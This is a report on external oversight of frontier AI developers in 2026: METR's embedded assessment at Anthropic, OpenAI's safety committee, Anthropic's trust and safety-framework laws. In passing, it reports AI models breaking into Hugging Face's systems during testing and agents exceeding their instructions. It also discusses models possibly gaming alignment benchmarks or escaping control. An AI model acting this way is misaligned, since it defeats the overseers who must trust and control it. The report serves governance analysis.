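Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Because the work began before Amodei made his pledge, it is only a partial test of the terms announced in October.

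Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected, according to Brinsa. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each model had become available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

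Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR got its figure of about 1.9 by comparing how fast the score grew before and after October 2025.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The estimate also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for this lower number, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

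METR combined the benchmark results with interviews and internal records. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR then had to estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, and guessed about 80%. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but much less sure about the other possible causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

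In informal Slack polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is compatible with only a doubling of the company's overall rate of progress, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. Brinsa writes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

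METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders very much want to know this division, and it takes little judgment to interpret, unlike the pace of research. The cancellation also shows that Anthropic could still decide which questions METR would answer, so employee-like access differs from an employee's job or an auditor's mandate.

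### What the redactions took out

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Like McCandlish, the company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. It did both, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR says its table and the notes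 in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

These rights keep readers from being misled into thinking that the published evidence was complete and that METR found it sufficient. Readers learn that something important is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they cannot tell whether METR interpreted it correctly.

Anthropic's redactions matter more than usual here because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had to weigh conflicting evidence, and its own team did not fully agree, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty. METR acknowledged that they must do so "much more than would be ideal."

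Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. An estimate of algorithmic progress could tell a competitor which kinds of research are working, and a description of Anthropic's bottlenecks could save that competitor months. Anyone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly has reason to want such details kept secret. But the same reason would justify hiding almost any good evidence about the speed of research, including evidence that embarrassed the company. Apollo's ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable would not help much, since Anthropic could give another reason for each deletion.

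METR's rights are most useful when a company cares about what readers infer. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, which made the redactions themselves news. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both mention them in their headlines. The redactions kept the evidence secret but brought Anthropic some unwelcome attention.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Amodei supported his proposal with a precedent from banking, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic made a similar comparison in October. It fits the daily work quite well, because someone in the building can see how procedures operate, ask the person who wrote a document what it means, and notice when two departments give different answers.

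A bank supervisor has authority that METR lacks. The supervisor can demand records, order a bank to change its practices and penalise it for refusing, and the bank cannot dismiss the supervisor. When Anthropic dropped the compute check, METR could only mention this in its report.

Bank supervisors can also tolerate secrecy better than METR can. In the United States they keep most of what they learn in examinations confidential, but they can act on it themselves. METR depends on other people to act, so each redaction weakens its only means of influence. Transluce has partly avoided this problem, because the board committee will receive its unredacted findings even if the public does not. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, so the information stays within the organisation under review.

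Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in decisions. Neither set of terms requires a company to delay a model because an evaluator objects.

### Too small, too close and easy to dismiss

The newsletter writer SE Gyges made the harshest criticism of the banking comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), answering the title's question with "No." Gyges wrote in mid-September, after Amodei's pledge but before either company had announced its terms.

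Gyges objects first to METR's closeness to the companies. METR had disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

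The financial argument is less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is worth money. METR also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

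METR was also small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Gyges doubts that it could even record what the company is doing. Finally, Anthropic can expel METR whenever it likes, which gives METR's staff a reason to avoid offending it. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight.

METR has not claimed the powers that Gyges says it lacks. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". This undercuts the accusation that METR misled people about its role, but it supports the main point. A company should not count METR's work as oversight if METR itself does not call it that.

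METR mostly handles conflicts of interest by disclosing them. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. In the November assessment, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is close to what Gyges feared.

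METR's conduct in November is some evidence against the concern that evaluators hold back criticism to please their hosts. It told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, criticised the wording of the risk report and complained about the redactions. It could easily have left these things out. But nobody can see the criticisms that evaluators decide not to make, so a few blunt reports cannot settle the question.

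Staffing seems to have limited the evaluators less than permission did, at least in this case. Two and a half people produced a useful estimate in eleven weeks, but they could not complete the compute check because Anthropic had withdrawn it. More staff would not have solved that problem or prevented the redactions. METR can also grow, since it raised about $71 million in commitments for a wide range of projects in the six months to August 2026. Still, the six people at Anthropic make up about a sixth of the workforce that Gyges counted, so METR could not put similar teams into many companies without hiring.

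The objection about personal ties is harder to answer. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it, but not friends of its staff. Its safety framework does exclude people with close personal ties to staff from the external reviews it requires. Extending that rule to embedded evaluators would be an easy improvement, though it might exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models.

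### Publishing evidence before certifying safety

All this assumes that an evaluator's main job is to check whether a company's claims are true. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this gets the priorities backwards. She was again speaking for herself, six weeks before METR published its findings about Anthropic.

Cotra argues that research on the risk of losing control of AI is too immature to support certificates. Nobody has a settled method for testing whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Good results on a company's alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model has learned to do well on those benchmarks. Most of the companies' claims are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

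She wants evaluators to investigate like scientists, by forming hypotheses, looking for many kinds of evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Standards would come later, when people agree on the risks and on which precautions work. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could make up their own minds about the difficult judgments.

Publishing would also let companies learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to exchange details in private. Cotra says researchers already study other companies' reports for practical ideas, though the reports usually lack enough detail. Outside scientists, who do not profit from faster development as company employees do, could also join the debate. People could judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones.

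That last benefit answers Gyges better than any promise of independence. If METR showed its evidence and reasoning, its social ties would matter less, because critics could look for mistakes caused by those ties. The redactions at Anthropic prevented this check on the part of the assessment that relied most on METR's judgment.

EconoTimes reports that when Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the most important parts of METR's analysis. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

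Apollo Research prefers to start from developers' safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Its four claims about OpenAI's models are more specific than the vague assurances Cotra criticises, so the two approaches may lead to much the same work. They differ more in what a good result would mean. A single clear case could disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but if Apollo finds no such case, it may only have looked in the wrong places. Other researchers can judge how reassuring that result is if Apollo publishes how it searched, but not if it can publish only that the claim held up.

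Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had an appendix on its methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader's interpretation of the report would be about as good as her own, which METR could not have said of its Anthropic assessment.

Her proposal is easiest to apply to safety techniques, which companies should want their competitors to copy. It is harder to apply to evidence about the speed of research, because the details that would let outsiders check METR's estimate might also help other developers go faster. A company could show such evidence to a few outside scientists under nondisclosure agreements, and they could report whether they agreed with METR. This would check METR's judgment while keeping the details private, though the company would probably want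 to approve the scientists.

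## Boards, trusts and committees that can delay a model

A few bodies within the AI companies' own governance can delay a model, at least formally. The most important are a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and a trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. METR and the other embedded evaluators can warn the public about a model but cannot delay it.

### What a body needs to stop a release

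A board, trust or committee needs a legal right to stop a release. Otherwise it can only give advice, which management is free to ignore. It also needs to hear about problems early, because withdrawing a model that customers already use costs a company much more than postponing its release.

The evidence on a single model can include scores on hundreds of benchmarks, and directors who meet a few times a year are unlikely to find the weak point without their own analysts. Members also need to be able to oppose a release without risking their seats or income.

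A weakness in one part of a committee's design can undo the others. A committee with a full veto will still approve everything if executives choose what it reads and the summaries are always reassuring. But a strong committee may also rarely use its veto, because staff who expect a refusal fix the problem before asking for approval.

### The agreements behind OpenAI's committee

In 2024, after a 90-day review of its safety practices, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee that year. According to The Decoder, senior managers would brief the committee on major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release.

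OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. The nonprofit kept control of the new business, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general have an interest in taking credit for the change, but the final structure did differ from the original proposal on the point they cared about most.

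The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safeguards. It also lets the committee halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so the committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

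The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the safety information that its directors receive. But if executives keep an incident from the board, nothing in the agreement ensures that the chair will hear about it.

Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements also made those powers harder to remove. The nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, a San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Anthropic, by comparison, can rewrite its safety framework whenever its board approves.

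### Two formal delays and an unknown number of others

In the same interview, in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to a transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. He said that many other times, the committee's questions or requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model, and that the company had not pushed back.

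The delayed model releases are good evidence that the committee's reviews were substantive, but it is hard to say how long the delays were. Kolter did not identify the models or explain what OpenAI fixed in the meantime, and a delay could mean a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for better security.

The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. If OpenAI can't release a model until the committee has finished its review, every unanswered question delays the release, so staff have a reason to prepare answers before the committee asks. An advisory panel could ask the same questions, but the company could release the model without answering them.

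The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee's judgment, or that the committee asked only for delays the managers could easily accept.

### Overlapping boards and missing staff

Not For Private Gain counted ten directors on the nonprofit's board in its September 2026 assessment, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nine have duties to both organisations, which can conflict. Under the California agreement they must take annual training on those duties, and the company's own compliance officer helps to deliver it.

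The coalition also found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the committee in 2024, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026 run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. The committee sometimes has to delay a model, and customers may well want a better model soon, though they have no obvious reason to want an unsafe one.

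Even a director with no such ties oversees a nonprofit whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, a stake the coalition valued at close to $200 billion. A long delay that hurt the company would also leave less money for the nonprofit's grants. The rule against considering shareholders' profits is meant to address this, but outsiders can't observe what directors consider when they vote.

All the committee's members work part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff helps them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. It had no chief executive as of September. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking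 organization". The coalition worries that insiders no longer think of the nonprofit as an overseer, but Taylor's reply is weak evidence of how he sees oversight because the question was about research.

The committee appears to lack analysts even though the company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could presumably demand a team of safety analysts now, but most of its members are also directors of the company that would pay for the team.

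The coalition's most serious question concerns the committee's role before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but as of September it had not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about warning signs that staff had noticed earlier. The power to halt releases could not have prevented a breach during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so outsiders cannot tell whether tests like these needed the committee's consent.

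### OpenAI's response and its first mission report

OpenAI has answered few of these criticisms directly. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the company did not respond to a request for details about how it would preserve the independence of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI's clearest response was to appoint Paul Christiano to the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on AI standards. He can observe the company's board but cannot vote on it. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argued that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen its governance. In his government job,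 he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

OpenAI had promised California and Delaware that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from the agreement's first anniversary, says Christiano's appointment met this requirement but not its intent, because only two of 11 directors now sit solely on the nonprofit's board. California's version calls for one "current" director besides Kolter, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. That would have reduced the number of directors on both boards from nine to eight, whereas adding Christiano left it at nine. Delaware's version simply requires two nonprofit-only directors.

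The appointment changes the committee more than the board. The committee had four members in November 2025. If all four are still on it, it now has five members, two of whom are technical specialists with no seat on the company's board. Their expertise makes the committee less dependent on managers to explain the evidence, though it still has no known staff.

OpenAI's company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it when the coalition wrote in September. The coalition wanted the report to explain when the committee had used its powers, what resources it had, how it learned of incidents and what counts as a "safety and security" decision. But the agreement only requires the report to demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

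### GPT-6.1 Astra and management's own bar

OpenAI's management has been responsible for the most visible delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company would slow development of a model called Astra until it had the right safeguards. Internal tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

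OpenAI was following its framework, but the framework did not specify which safeguards a critical model needed. The company had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that staff therefore had to improvise. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year and had not updated it for 17 months. It may have reviewed it and decided to change nothing, but the text did not mention the committee's power under the 2025 agreements to stop a deployment. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would update the framework.

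On September 28 OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

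Beaumont does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, and no known account ties it to the decision. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may still have taken part. Kolter's testimony doesn't show whether it did, because he gave it more than four months earlier.

Unlike outside reviewers, managers see test results as they come in, can order more tests, and can act on the same day. They can also apply a higher standard than the written policy, and Jain did not claim that the model had crossed any threshold in the framework. But OpenAI did not explain exactly what the standard was, so outsiders could not check whether it had changed by November, when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra.

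OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to appear careful that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, Altman was calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Managers may well have made the right decision for the right reasons, but the Astra delay does not show what they would do when a model is profitable, competitors are close and nobody outside is paying attention, which is when an independent committee matters most.

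### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from individual releases. It owns a special class of shares, Class T, which it uses to elect and remove directors. Under the plan described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements should insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

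*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees in late October, with a fifth seat empty. They were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The four are more obviously independent of Anthropic than most of OpenAI's directors are of OpenAI, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

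Suppose the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagreed. Unless this was one of the cases in which they could refuse the risk report, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected that the chief executive should be overruled. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try to persuade the new directors. The power to replace directors is a serious threat to a management that repeatedly ignores safety, but it is a slow way to stop a particular model, because Anthropic could release the model before the trustees had found a new director.

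The trust also had less control of the board in October than its formal majority suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors but that one of its four seats was vacant. The chief executive would break a three-to-three tie among the remaining directors, so he could have settled a matter in his own favour if only the trust's three directors had voted to overrule him.

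In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This can partly make up for its lack of technical expertise. But the power comes from Anthropic's safety framework, so the board could take it away.

Anthropic described more of the structure in October, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust generally has no vote on matters that go to all shareholders. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of those votes, including votes for the directors whom the trust does not elect. Lichtenberg explains that this share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

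| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power over a release | Can halt it directly | Can refuse some risk reports; otherwise acts through directors |
| Technical evidence | Management's briefings, and the chair sees what the company's directors see | Risk reports, regular briefings and outside reviews on request |
| Members | Directors of the nonprofit, most of whom also direct the company | Trustees with no financial interest, who choose their successors |
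| Protection against change | Notice to the attorneys general, and a court for disputes | A permanent share, but an unpublished trust agreement |
| Delays made public | Two formal requests, plus others caused by questions | None known |

Investors who buy the new shares will have almost no influence over any of this. They will share the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, and Anthropic warns that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote. This protects safety decisions from shareholders who want faster growth, but it also prevents shareholders who want more caution from requiring it.

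An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic's S-1 filing answers part of this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. The trust therefore seems less at risk from outside investors than the critique suggested, and more at risk from the people it oversees. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

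If he is right, the trust is a weak check on the founders. It may be a useful check on their successors, and it may protect the founders from outside pressure to put profits first, but neither role involves delaying a model over the founders' objections.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish a new report every year. OpenAI's committee has no regular publication of its own, and the public learned about its delays only because its chair testified in a lawsuit.

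Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that such differences in structure matter much. She compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and argues that all three end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, because AI is so expensive that they must keep attracting capital. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since delays usually cost money, but it doesn't refute her, because a company can postpone several models and still release all of them. A better test would be a profitable model that a company never released because its committee objected, and there is no public record of one.

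### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

Lévesque describes Google's parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. In March 2019 Google tried to bring in outside views through an eight-person advisory council. The council was to meet four times that year to consider difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would have no power to stop a product.

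The council never met. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

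Acquisti's withdrawal added to the pressure on Google but did not change any product, since the council had not yet advised on one. The employees had more effect than the council, though they changed the review itself. Google had picked the members without first checking whether its staff would accept them.

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 to advise it on new police technology. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose. The board could not have forced this decision, so an advisory body can evidently influence a product when the company is willing to listen.

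In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which trained police would use drones armed with Tasers. The members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones and proposed putting them in schools to stop shootings. Members had urged the company not to make the announcement, which came from chief executive Rick Smith.

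Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused its project to put armed drones in schools within days of announcing it. The resignations seem to have achieved what the board's vote had not. They embarrassed the company publicly and made it difficult for Axon to claim that independent experts were guiding its work. But many other people had also condemned the plan, and Axon might have backed down anyway.

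The members got this result by giving up their positions. They could no longer see Axon's plans early or vote on the next one. Axon had only paused the drone, so it could return to the idea without them.

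## Laws that require review on a fixed date

Google could dissolve its advisory council after nine days because it had set the council up voluntarily. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers in the European Union have comparable duties under the AI Act.

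### What the laws require

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

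SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, security and how the company revises the framework itself. The company decides what to promise on each subject, but it must comply with what it has written. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for these plans.

A company covered by the law must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so companies have some room to treat a change as too small to require a justification.

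Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The state keeps these summaries confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. GovAI thinks Anthropic's voluntary public risk reports contain broadly similar information.

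New York's RAISE Act contains the same review clause. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the clause as effective on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act, also creates an office to administer the act. The office can write new rules, including one requiring companies to send it their frameworks, and must approve any reporting schedule other than the three-month one. The largest developers pay the office's costs and must file a disclosure statement with it every two years.

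The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking regulator, but S. 8828 does not give the office a bank examiner's power to enter a company and inspect its records.

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply.

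OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties in Europe and California. The framework describes how OpenAI applies the Code. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months. It will also decide every six months whether to update the risk report for each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model qualifies under the Code as similarly safe or safer.

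The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force |
| Who must review | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
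| How often | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, as OpenAI applies the Code |
| What the company publishes after a material change | New text and justification within 30 days | New text and justification within 30 days | OpenAI promises a list of changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Inspection | No specific power | No specific power, but the office can require more reporting | The Commission can evaluate models |
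| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. A company with revenue of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million.

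### A duty to review, but not to consult or improve

Both states require only that a company review its framework, which it can do without consulting anyone or improving anything. Summaries of the law can suggest a broader duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) states that frameworks "must be updated at least once a year", but SB 53 requires an update only if one is appropriate.

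A company could reread its framework, decide that it is still adequate and publish nothing, because it only has to publish changes. Outsiders would not know how long the review had taken. The company could also weaken the framework. It would have to publish a justification for a material change, but neither state sets a standard for the justification.

Neither state lists a missed annual review as grounds for a fine. In both states, the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. A company that has promised annual reviews in its framework, as OpenAI has, would break the framework by missing one and could be fined. A company with vaguer revision plans would be harder to penalise, though the attorney general might argue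 that an unreviewed framework is not a compliant document.

This question has probably not come up yet. By early December, SB 53 had been in force for just over 11 months, so the first annual reviews are only now coming due.

At OpenAI, the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but OpenAI does not say whether either body must approve them.

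Neither state requires a company to consult outsiders about its framework. Under SB 53, the company must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks, and the report that accompanies each new model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved. SB 53 requires stakeholder consultation only by California's Department of Technology, which must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

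SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who manage the risk of serious incidents report dangers anonymously, and to give whoever files a report monthly updates on the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them personally. Members of the public are entitled to less, because a company only has to give them a way to contact it.

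A mid-2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required an outside audit every year from 2030, and earlier drafts of New York's law also included outside audits, but New York's final law omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states also reduced the fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York had planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports.

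An auditor would have had to examine a company's safety practices even in a year when the company saw no reason to change them. That would have addressed the main weakness of the annual review, that the company carries it out alone. There is still a reasonable case for waiting. Cotra's argument that the science is too immature for safety certificates also applies to compulsory audits, and Anthropic has argued that there are no well-established organisations to carry out broader external reviews.

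The European rules come closest to a duty to improve. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if its assessment under the Code shows that it has not followed its framework or needs new measures to keep following it. It also promises to keep the framework "state-of-the-art", a standard that should become more demanding as other developers find better safeguards. Even under these rules, the commitment to consultation is weaker, since OpenAI promises to seek outside input only when it chooses.

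### OpenAI's two frameworks

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so each promise the company adds to that document creates a legal risk. A company can reduce the risk by putting its more ambitious promises in a different document. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and kept its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separate. According to GovAI, Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

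Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new document a "watered-down version" of the old one. The coalition's comparison focuses on four subjects:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the most dangerous abilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy while the remaining risk is unacceptable; no explicit promise to halt development |
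| Outside testing | Work with third parties on evaluations and stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | Determines threat models, when a model crosses a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations and can propose changes to the framework |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for risks from a model circumventing oversight |

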